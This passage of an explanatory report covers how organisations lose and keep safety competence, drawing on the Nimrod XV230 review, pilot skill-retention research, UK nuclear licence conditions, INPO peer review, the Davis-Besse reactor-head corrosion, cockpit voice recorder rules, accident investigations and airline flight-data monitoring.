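The ministry deducted expected savings from budgets at the start of each year, so a unit that did not make those savings ran short of money. By mid-2002 the organisation had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. It then accepted a recommendation from the consultancy McKinsey to cut its staff by 20 to 40 per cent.

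The ministry also spread authority across about 100 new project teams, each managing its equipment from purchase to disposal, and removed layers of management that had audited such work. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and stopped full airworthiness audits. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had produced the 1998 warning, also disappeared. Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a senior tier of airworthiness authority above him.

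Experience was also harder to build up. Promotion in the armed forces depended on moving quickly through two-year postings, so officers often left just as they came to know a job. In 2002 the logistics organisation's safety director described an "ever decreasing pool" of qualified and experienced people. Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, who took charge of the organisation that September, was a career helicopter pilot and not an engineer. He told Haddon-Cave that he had not considered himself fully qualified for the post and had taken a two-week business course to prepare.

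Haddon-Cave concluded that these changes were a significant cause of the loss of XV230. They help explain why Baber's team was distracted and why nobody above it noticed. They explain much less about BAE and QinetiQ, which had their own staff and managers. The older arrangements had not been reliable either. The RAF still had a chief engineer when each of the three dangerous modifications went into service.

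### Replies from those criticised

General Sir Sam Cowan, the logistics organisation's first head, had chosen the 20 per cent target. He said it was aspirational and could have been 15 or 25 per cent. He denied cutting anyone's budget to meet it, and said managers would assess the risk of each change as it arose. Haddon-Cave replied that people lower down had to treat the target as an order, and that the combined effect of the changes still had to be considered even if each was assessed separately.

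Cowan had broken no specific rule. From April 2000, Britain's civil nuclear sites had to assess how reorganisation would affect safety, but the MOD did not adopt a similar requirement until 2006. Haddon-Cave thought responsible leadership required an assessment anyway.

Pledger said he had no say in the target he inherited and an officer given such a posting had to "salute smartly and get on with it". When he arrived, the organisation had made only about a quarter of the saving with nearly half the time gone, and the invasion of Iraq was six months away. Haddon-Cave agreed that Pledger had inherited a very difficult task, but criticised him for not questioning the timetable.

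Baber told the coroner's inquest that the hazard assessment contained a mistake, and that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe if the team had known what it later learned. A BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* gives his evidence.

BAE and QinetiQ said little when the review came out. BAE stated that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the exact source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage is gone. It does not address the criticism of the safety case, which would have been just as incomplete if XV230 had landed safely. QinetiQ wanted time to study the report and said it would seek to learn from it.

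*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a campaigning website, defends the officers Haddon-Cave named. It claims that they had no right of reply, which is hard to reconcile with the long exchanges he published with Cowan and Pledger. Its more serious objection is that airworthiness had been failing since the 1980s, and that by starting his account in 1998 Haddon-Cave blamed people for problems they had inherited while praising some of those who caused them. The age of the design flaws gives this argument some support, but it doesn't excuse anyone who approved the safety case without reading it.

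### The Military Aviation Authority and named duty holders

Haddon-Cave based his recommendations on four principles: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. He also wanted the MOD to develop the reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures that Reason had described, and he added a questioning culture to Reason's list.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The four it rejected included a new name for safety cases and a professional body for safety experts. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, concentrated on a new aviation authority, the management of airworthiness and the ministry's relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

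The Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal. It writes the safety rules for military flying and audits whether people follow them. Its head reported to the MOD's most senior civil servant, so the authority was independent of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft but not of the ministry.

Haddon-Cave also wanted named duty holders at three levels, from the top of each service down to the unit. A duty holder is an officer responsible for the risk to life from the flying under their command, and is advised by a chief engineer and a senior operator. Officers may delegate airworthiness authority by letter, but they remain responsible. Under the old arrangements, the people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case could each assume that somebody else had read it.

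In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel checked what the authority had done. The results below come from its report, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*.

| Haddon-Cave's recommendation | Position in 2012 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A single airworthiness regulator | In place, and duty holders recognised its authority | The civil aviation regulator had no seat on its advisory committee |
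| Ring-fenced money and staff | Accepted only in principle | The authority had never been fully staffed |
| Duty holders at three levels | In place, and they understood risk to life | The idea had further to spread within units |
| Regular audits by skilled inspectors | Under way, with action plans that the authority tracked | One duty holder said reports were slow to reach the unit |
| Chartered engineers with front-line experience | Required by the rules | It was unclear what experience civilians needed, or how recent military engineers' experience was |
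| Central reporting of incidents | Running on one computer system | Staff were too busy to make full use of the data |

The staffing gap is the most worrying of these results. The ministry had created the authority partly because it had let its own expertise decline, yet two years later some of the new posts were still empty. The government had also declined to ring-fence the authority's budget, so the authority had to bid for money through the ministry's ordinary planning process. Another round of defence cuts could weaken the regulator along with the units it regulates.

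The audit came early, and for many recommendations the panel could confirm only that an arrangement existed. At least the basic structure has lasted. The Military Aviation Authority's *1000 Series* (2024), a list of its rules, still contains a regulation on duty holders, and in a proposed rule change the Military Aviation Authority (2025) assumes that they remain in post. A notice from the Military Aviation Authority (2022) refers to a "live" safety case for each type of aircraft, which a duty holder or equivalent manager reviews every year. An annual review should stop a safety case from going unread, if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to challenge it.

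## How pilots and nuclear operators keep their competence

Airlines and nuclear power stations work under rules meant to prevent the kind of decline in expertise that preceded the Nimrod accident. They have to guard against the loss of individuals' practised skills, of qualified people, and of the organisation's knowledge of why it does things as it does.

A captain who has not flown an approach by hand for a year may be rusty even though her licence is valid, and practice should restore the skill. But if a power station loses half its reactor operators, extra practice for the others won't fill the empty shifts. The station has to recruit, and training a replacement may take years.

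Organisational knowledge is the hardest of these to check. Suppose a plant keeps one valve locked because opening it once flooded a pump room, and the last engineer who remembers the flood retires. The plant is still fully staffed and everyone has passed their tests, but one of them could reasonably suggest removing the lock. In Britain's nuclear industry, the Safety Directors Forum's *Organisational Capability Working Group* describes a lack of organisational capability as a common theme in major accidents, citing Bhopal and Fukushima.

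### Recent flying, simulator checks and line checks

A pilot's licence shows that its holder once reached the required standard. Recent-experience rules also require the pilot to have flown lately. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot who has not must make three more while supervised by a check pilot, often in a simulator, and one of the take-offs must include a simulated engine failure.

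An airline can enforce this rule using its ordinary records. But the rule counts only take-offs and landings, so a pilot can satisfy it without navigating by hand or dealing with a faulty instrument. Long-haul pilots may struggle to get even three landings, because several pilots share each flight and it lands only once.

Simulator checks cover some of what the rule leaves out. Under the FAA's standard schedule, a captain has a simulator session every six months. At least one a year is a formal proficiency check, and the other may be training. The examiner can simulate an engine failure at the worst moment of a take-off, which would be too dangerous to do with passengers on board. Captains also have a line check every year, when a check pilot watches them fly an ordinary route to see whether they follow procedures and work well with colleagues, though most people take more care when an examiner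 is watching. The FAA also lets airlines replace the standard schedule with approved programmes of their own.

These intervals should reflect how fast people forget. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but were much worse at recalling procedures, doing calculations and picturing where the aircraft was. Similarly, American rules for pilots in general let someone flying alone in good visibility go almost two years without practice, but set a six-month limit for flying on instruments.

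### What 16 airline pilots had forgotten

Airline pilots rarely stop flying for four months, but computers do much of the flying, so pilots can log hundreds of hours a year with little practice at flying by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects their skills.

The researchers recruited seven captains and nine first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. All were volunteers, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, mostly in a NASA simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat. He did whatever the participant asked but, unlike a real copilot, did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

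The researchers tested the pilots' handling of the aircraft by taking away its automation in stages. The pilots first used the autopilot. They then flew by hand while following a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Finally, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this last method on real flights.

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. During the arrival, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 10 per cent of occasions when flying by hand, with or without the flight director, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 38 per cent of their assigned speeds with the flight director and 6 per cent without it.

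Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route and draws the map. They had all learned to do this in early training, but none still practised it.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
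| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Turn to the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error. Nearly all could still work the old equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to read the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture was "flat-out intellectual work".

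The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly switching off the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. With one exception, the pilots always remarked that something was wrong, but they often failed to handle the fault correctly. When one altimeter began to lag, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct.

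Blocked sensors then made every airspeed reading wrong. All but one pilot followed the false speed until the control column shook, a warning that the wings are about to lose lift. Half of the pilots set off that warning between four and 13 times. Those who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspected that such training covers only a few familiar faults. If so, pilots might learn to pass recurrent checks without learning to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, which would be a serious limitation.

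About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else about 20 per cent of the time when the navigation computer was on, compared with 5 per cent when they had to do the navigation themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. This fits the idea that pilots keep their navigation skills by following what the computer does and lose them by letting it run unmonitored, but it doesn't prove it, because some people may be both more distractible and worse at navigating.

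The experiment was also small, with sixteen volunteers on one type of aircraft. The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they had to infer the decline from what the pilots said about their early training. A helpful copilot would also have caught some of the errors. Still, the pattern of hand skills lasting while mental skills fade matches the 1971 result, which came from a different kind of inactivity.

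However, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann reported in 2016 that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. Since March 2019, the FAA has required US airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the fault that caused the 747 pilots the most trouble. In 2022 the agency published non-binding advice on manual flying and on monitoring the automation.

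### Licence conditions at British nuclear sites

Pilots' competence can be tested individually, but a nuclear site also has to show that it has enough competent people in the right jobs. In Britain, three of the 36 standard conditions in the site's licence make this a legal duty.

- **Condition 10** requires suitable training for everyone on the site who is responsible for work that may affect safety.
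- **Condition 12** allows only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to do such work. A fitter with the right certificate who has never worked on that kind of pump may not qualify. For some operations the site must also appoint authorised people to control and supervise them.
- **Condition 36** requires adequate money and staff, and control over any change to the organisation that may affect safety. The regulator, the ONR, can order a site to halt a reorganisation.

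ONR's guide for inspectors on the last of these conditions, *LC 36*, refers them to the nuclear baseline. In this document, a site sets out its structure, staffing and competences and shows that they are enough to manage nuclear safety. According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline*, it is also the starting point for assessing later changes. Without a baseline, managers could cut ten posts this year and ten the next, and call each cut small.

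ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* covers the expertise that a nuclear site must keep even when it hires contractors. An intelligent customer knows enough to specify the work, supervise the contractor and judge the result. The Nimrod team was not an intelligent customer for its safety case.

### A worked example: cutting a team of eight

Suppose a site employs eight criticality specialists, who make sure that stored nuclear material cannot start a chain reaction by accident. Managers want to save money by cutting the team to six, and two people have volunteered to leave. ONR expects the site to control such a change under condition 36, so the managers have to show that six people are enough.

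They first work out that the site needs 1,000 days of specialist work a year. Each person can supply 180 days after holidays, training and ordinary sickness, so six people can supply 1,080. On these figures, the cut seems just about acceptable.

The next step is to look for vulnerabilities. The industry's guide to good practice, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), also includes this step. Only three of the eight specialists understand an old storage building with unusual shelving and poor drawings, and both volunteers are among them. Every safety assessment of that building needs one specialist to write it and another to check it. One of the three must also be available to advise in an emergency.

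If each of the three experts is available on 80 per cent of days and their absences are unrelated, all three will be away at once on 0.8 per cent of days (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or about three days a year. If only one expert remains, the building will have no expert available on 20 per cent of days.

| Test | Eight now | Six, if both volunteers leave | Seven, if one volunteer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
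| Days of work available (1,000 needed) | 1,440 | 1,080 | 1,260 |
| Days available if one person is ill all year | 1,260 | 900 | 1,080 |
| Specialists who know the old building | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Days a year with none of them available | About 3 | 73 | About 15 |
| Can one write an assessment and another check it? | Yes | No | Yes |

A team of six would be too small. One long illness would leave it 100 days short, nobody could check assessments of the old building, and that building would have no expert for 73 days a year. A better plan would be to let one volunteer go now and pay the other to stay until a successor has qualified. The two remaining experts could then take their holidays at different times, which would remove most of the 15 uncovered days.

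The calculation is easy, but someone has to know that the old building is unusual. If the managers had listed all eight people as "criticality specialist", they would have stopped at 1,080 days and approved the cut. The baseline therefore depends on an accurate description of what each person can do, and the site has to update it whenever someone leaves or learns a new job.

### How America's nuclear companies check one another

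The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American nuclear plants, and a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), tries to hold them to a higher standard than the law does. The companies that run the plants set up INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because a disaster at any plant could ruin them all. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. The companies' chief executives sit on its board, and member dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million.

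INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO checks competence in two main ways.

The first is accreditation of training. INPO evaluates each plant's training programmes for the people who operate, maintain and support the reactor, and a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether they meet the standard. Accreditation comes up for renewal every six years. If a programme has serious problems, the board can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. NRC staff may observe the board's work, and former NRC executives take part in it.

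INPO also sends teams to see how people do their jobs. A full peer review traditionally brings 18 to 25 experts to a plant, some of them on loan from other companies. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and engineering, and assess the safety culture. A smaller team visits around two years later, its size depending on the plant's recent performance. For 2025, INPO expected its members to lend about 650 people for short assignments. A visiting maintenance supervisor can recognise a bad repair, and may also learn a better repair method to use at their own plant.

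After the visit, the team briefs the company's chief executive, and the plant gets an overall grade from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential because it thinks staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read them. The pressure on chief executives therefore comes mainly from one another. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's Cook nuclear units but knew less about two units at its Conesville power station.

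A poor INPO review can also raise a company's insurance rates, even though the public never hears about it. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, have told INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports. NEIL looks for problems that might make a plant harder to insure.

If a company still refuses to act, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership, but it cannot shut down a reactor. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, it promises to make sure the NRC is told.

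INPO credits this system with large improvements in safety and reliability over more than four decades, and reports that far fewer plants now get low grades. That is plausible, but INPO assigns the grades itself, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Progress has also been uneven, with emergency shutdowns rising in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. In 2024 INPO issued a new standard on proficiency because it saw gaps there, so accredited training had evidently not been enough to prevent them. INPO runs the same programme for plants abroad. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place said that its work at Koeberg in South Africa was exactly the same as at Byron in Illinois.

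### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel. The nozzle tipped sideways as they withdrew their machine, because acid in leaking coolant had eaten away the steel that should have held it. The cavity went through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to contain the reactor's pressure. The lining held, although it was not designed for that purpose. A US Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the discovery as a matter of chance.

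Reactors of this kind use boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks out and boils away, the acid stays behind as a crust. Dry white crystals do little harm, but wet acid can dissolve steel at up to about four inches a year, and the rust turns the deposits red or brown.

The plant's staff had seen such deposits for years. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, inspection videos from 1996, 1998 and 2000 showed the deposits growing and getting redder. In 2000 the camera got stuck in them, and the people watching spoke of "mountains" of boron. Staff removed some of the deposits and restarted the reactor. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* adds that acid and corrosion particles were clogging the filters of radiation monitors and acid had built up on the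 building's air coolers.

All three kinds of competence had weakened. The plant's engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation. Of the 21 engineers who looked after individual systems, 11 had less than three years' experience of that work. Three different people had been responsible for the reactor's cooling system since 1995, so nobody followed the deposits from one inspection to the next. The engineer who coordinated the programme against acid corrosion also looked after several other systems.

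Davis-Besse also lost knowledge it had gained from an earlier incident. In 1998, boric acid completely dissolved one nut on a valve at the plant and almost completely dissolved another. The company responded with an hour of training, which taught staff that red or brown deposits meant corroding steel and included a test question on this. Some who took the course still did not understand the sign when they saw it on the reactor lid, and some who later helped to clean the lid had not taken it. In May 2001, when the cavity in the lid was probably already growing, a Davis-Besse engineer ended a talk with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!" after presenting the lessons from the valve to an industry workshop.

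Internal auditors did no better. They praised the engineers for persistence in making sure the lid was thoroughly clean after the 2000 inspection, but they had relied on the paperwork and had not looked at the lid or watched the videos.

Outside reviewers noticed the plant's long history of leaks and the damaged valve, but the NRC's task force found that they did not connect these symptoms. The task force did not name the reviewers in that finding, and INPO keeps its reviews confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to know what its own reviewers saw or what grade they gave. But the plant's owner was an INPO member throughout, so neither accreditation nor peer review led anyone to the cavity in time.

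Even a good peer review might miss it. A visiting team sees the control room, the training centre and the records, but can't get to the reactor lid while the plant is running. Experienced visitors may also share their hosts' mistaken beliefs. Much of the industry, and the NRC, thought that acid on a hot lid would stay dry and harmless. Peer reviewers are better at spotting a plant that does worse than its neighbours than at questioning a belief that all the neighbours share.

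INPO's report on the corrosion became public only because someone leaked it to the *New York Times*. In it, INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The next year, INPO began sending specialist teams to examine reactor cooling systems for leaks and corrosion.

The NRC had failed as well. It had been preparing to order the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, then let it run until 16 February 2002. Its task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The owner, FirstEnergy, paid $28 million in fines. The reactor was ready to restart in 2004, but the NRC continued extra inspections until 2009 and reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organisations.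 BP's refineries had a monitor for a similar length of time, but the NRC, unlike BP's monitor, could have closed the plant.

### Retirements in aviation

Airlines now face turnover like Davis-Besse's as experienced staff retire. In October 2026 Mark Searle, director of safety at the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, told a conference that the next generation had to build on the safety culture of the departing one. He did not present the turnover as a crisis. Over the past decade the fatal accident rate had fallen from one in 3.5 million flights to one in 5.6 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Smart tech and human skill key to future air travel safety*, although accidents still killed 394 people in 2025.

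IATA wants airlines to pass on expertise in a planned way, through mentoring, training and succession planning. It also wants them to combine the judgement of older staff with the digital skills of younger ones, and to make sure people can still report mistakes without fear.

Mentoring is a sensible remedy for lost organisational knowledge, because a veteran can explain why a rule exists as well as what it requires. But it works only if the veteran and the successor overlap and the veteran has time to teach. Boeing's experts often lacked that time. The employer also has to pay two people to do one job for a while. A British nuclear site may have to pay for that overlap to satisfy its licence, whereas IATA can only encourage airlines to do so.

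Succession planning also has to cover skills that nobody uses on a normal day. IATA wants flights to remain safe when technology fails or someone tampers with it, and Searle pointed to growing interference with satellite navigation. A crew that can no longer trust its map display has to work out its own position. Most of the experienced 747 pilots in the NASA simulator made mistakes when they tried to navigate without a map display.

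## Flight recorders and the routine monitoring of ordinary flights

The NASA experiment exposed the 747 pilots' mistakes because researchers recorded how the pilots flew. Airliners in service also record their flights. The United States began requiring flight data recorders in 1958, according to *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs* (Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2012). At first, investigators used the recorders to explain accidents. Many airlines now also download data from ordinary flights, hoping to find risky flying before it leads to a crash.

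### What the two recorders store

An airliner has two flight recorders. One of them, the flight data recorder, stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the position of the controls. Regulators set a minimum list of what it must record, and many aircraft record far more.

The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' radio calls and the sound in the cockpit, usually from a microphone on the panel above and between them. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains how investigators use these recordings. Background noise can help them work out the engines' speed, or when a stall warning sounded and the landing gear came down. Conversation can reveal what the pilots believed was happening, which the flight data recorder's measurements cannot show.

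In both devices, the memory is in an armoured, heat-insulated case. A beacon sends out pulses of sound under water to help searchers find it. The latest voice recorders also have a battery to keep recording if the aircraft loses electrical power.

Data recorders keep at least the last 25 hours of flight. Voice recorders kept 30 minutes when they came into use in 1966, and later two hours. A voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and continually records over the oldest sound. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last two hours. After a lesser incident the recorder keeps running, so the crew has to switch it off soon after landing or it will record over the incident.

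In the United States, the NTSB normally takes the voice recorder to its laboratory, and the FAA can obtain the information from there. If the NTSB is not investigating, the FAA may take the recorder, which it later returns to the owner. FAA rules forbid the agency from using a cockpit recording to fine pilots or take action against their licences.

### From two hours to 25

In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the parallel runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before climbing away. By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the incident was, the voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

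In 2018, the NTSB asked the FAA to require 25-hour voice recorders on new aircraft. It listed 14 events since 2003 in which recorders had overwritten audio that investigators needed, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. That month, the recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 also overwrote its audio. In some cases, the aircraft had made several more flights before anyone reported the incident.

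Privacy was the main objection to the FAA's proposal. Thirty-seven commenters raised it, including several pilots' unions. They feared that someone might leak recordings, or that employers and prosecutors would use them to punish crews. A longer recording would also capture conversations from earlier flights that had nothing to do with the incident. Some commenters thought pilots would censor themselves, which could be dangerous if a copilot hesitated to correct a captain. In guidance attached to its investigation rules, ICAO acknowledges that pilots may see cockpit recording as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't face.

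The FAA replied that nobody had reported it misusing a recording and that its existing restrictions would still apply. This addresses pilots' fear of the regulator but not of their employers, since the agency said it had no authority over what an owner did with a recording once the device was returned. It told pilots to take that up with their airlines. The worry about self-censorship is harder to test. A two-hour recorder already captures everything pilots say on a short flight, so a longer one may not make them much more guarded in the air, although it does expose far more of their working day.

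Cost was a smaller obstacle for new aircraft. The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorder on an existing aircraft costs about $25,000, or $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft the FAA estimated were in service. The NTSB estimated that there were 13,500, which would lower the total to about $338 million. The FAA's rule excluded existing aircraft, but Congress had already passed a law in 2024 that covers existing airliners.

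The American dates below come from the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice to operators. The European dates come from *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/2338* and the UK CAA's rule for non-commercial aeroplanes, *NCC.IDE.A.160 Cockpit voice recorder*.

| Aircraft | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| US airline aircraft, and other airliners with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
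| The same types already in service | By 16 May 2030 |
| Other US aircraft of at least 27,000 kg with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter US aircraft outside airline service that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| EU aircraft over 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |
| UK non-commercial aeroplanes over 27,000 kg | If first certified on or after 1 January 2022 |

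Europe acted first, but its rule covers only newer aircraft. From 2030 the American law will reach older airliners as well.

### Investigations that do not assign blame

Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, as Desjardin (2020) sets out in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*. This rule against assigning blame also bound the Canadian board in the *Titan* case, but it doesn't stop police or courts from holding their own inquiries. The investigating authority must be independent of the country's aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere, which lets investigators criticise the regulator.

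The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built can also take part, with the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. In the United States, the NTSB brings manufacturers and airlines into its investigations directly, under its party process. These companies may understand the aircraft better than anyone, but they also have a strong interest in what the investigation finds. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study that the NTSB's chairman requested, recommended strengthening the party process.

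Other participating countries can comment on a draft of the report. The investigators must either amend the text or attach the comments, according to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023). A manufacturer's home country can therefore record its disagreement but cannot veto the conclusions.

Annex 13 also protects cockpit recordings, transcripts and witness statements. In the wording of an earlier edition, investigators could not release them for purposes other than accident or incident investigation unless the country's judicial authorities decided that disclosure outweighed the harm to this and future investigations. Annex 13 doesn't define a cockpit voice recording, so each country decides which devices the protection covers, as the pilots' federation IFALPA complains in *Protection of all cockpit recordings*.

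According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days, though they may keep it confidential. They should publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If they can't, they must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident describing their progress and any safety issues.

### The reports that never appeared

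Many countries don't meet these deadlines. AVweb reported in November 2026 that only 140 (52 per cent) of 268 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had completed investigations, counting commercial passenger and cargo flights by turbine-powered aircraft weighing at least 12,540 pounds. The figures are IATA's, taken from *Publication of Final Accident Investigation Reports*, a paper that ACVFFI, a federation of victims' families, submitted to ICAO in July 2025. By then, even the most recent of these accidents was more than 18 months old.

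The share of accidents with completed reports changes as late reports arrive. IATA, Flight Safety Foundation and IFALPA's *Improving the Timeliness of Final Accident Reports* gives an earlier count for the same years of 124 completed investigations out of 256. IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) gives a newer count for 2019 to 2023, in which 63 per cent of 203 accidents had completed reports.

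In The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, Mark Searle, IATA's safety director, nevertheless saw "no real sort of forward trajectory". IATA's own figures suggest slow progress, but they cover different periods, so the comparison is inexact.

AVweb also cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which 58 per cent of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024 had published final reports, but only 41 per cent of fatal ones did. China has yet to publish its final report on a China Eastern crash in 2022. By November 2026, India had not published one on the June 2025 Air India crash in Ahmedabad, which killed 260 people, though it had issued the required anniversary statement.

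Some countries lack the money, expertise and competent investigators needed for investigations, according to *Driving Safety*, a 2025 paper to ICAO from IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, which represent airlines, manufacturers and pilots. The paper also says that some investigators still report to a transport ministry, a justice ministry or the aviation regulator. Smaller countries could share a regional investigation body, which would help with the shortages but would not remove political pressure.

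Political pressure is strongest when someone may have brought an aircraft down deliberately or a government body may have been at fault. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that accidents involving conflict zones, suspected hostile acts or intelligence matters account for a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report. Adding investigators would not help if a government did not want the cause established.

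In March, ICAO (2026) announced changes to Annex 13 to deal with such conflicts of interest. ATCNews' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that the changes apply from 23 November 2028 and make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite outside observers. But a government may decline to take any of these steps, so the guidance is most likely to help governments that already want a credible report.

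### How an airline monitors ordinary flights

Accident reports can take years, and airlines have few accidents to learn from. Routine flight-data monitoring lets them learn from uneventful flights too. In the United States, this monitoring is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). A 2026 FAA document, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, still describes it as voluntary. The agency's active guidance on how to run a programme is still *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004).

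An airline first has to get the data off the aircraft. It can use the crash-protected recorder, but it usually installs a second device, called a quick access recorder, with a removable memory card. Some quick access recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. Mechanics typically collect the data every three to 20 days during scheduled maintenance, or the aircraft transmits it wirelessly.

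Software then scans each flight for events, in which a measurement passes a threshold the airline chose. A bank angle above 45 degrees might count as an event, with a higher severity level at 60 degrees. The airline might add the milder events to its statistics but investigate each severe one.

A team of experienced pilots and analysts checks whether the events are genuine. A broken sensor can produce an impossible speed reading, and an aircraft may appear to drift off course when its crew has correctly switched to a parallel runway. The FAA warns that this validation tends to take much longer than airlines expect, and that bad data can make the whole programme useless.

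The software hides details that could identify the crew. Only a **gatekeeper**, usually a working pilot chosen by the pilots' union, can trace an event back to the crew, and only for a limited time. If the team needs to know why something happened, the gatekeeper contacts the crew. Nobody else may approach a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement.

The pilots' association AOPA says gatekeepers may use radar and radio recordings to reconstruct what happened, such as whether the crew misheard an instruction. Afterwards the airline discards the identifying data and puts nothing in the pilots' files. AOPA accepts that this is an honour system.

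Before monitoring starts, the airline usually negotiates an agreement with the union on what the programme is for and how the airline will run it. American regulations do not stop an airline from using the data to discipline its own staff, so pilots have to negotiate that protection in the agreement.

Finally, the airline acts on what it finds. If a flight exceeded a structural limit, it may have to inspect the aircraft immediately. If events recur, it may change its training or procedures, or ask the manufacturer for a redesign.

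### A worked example: one bad approach path

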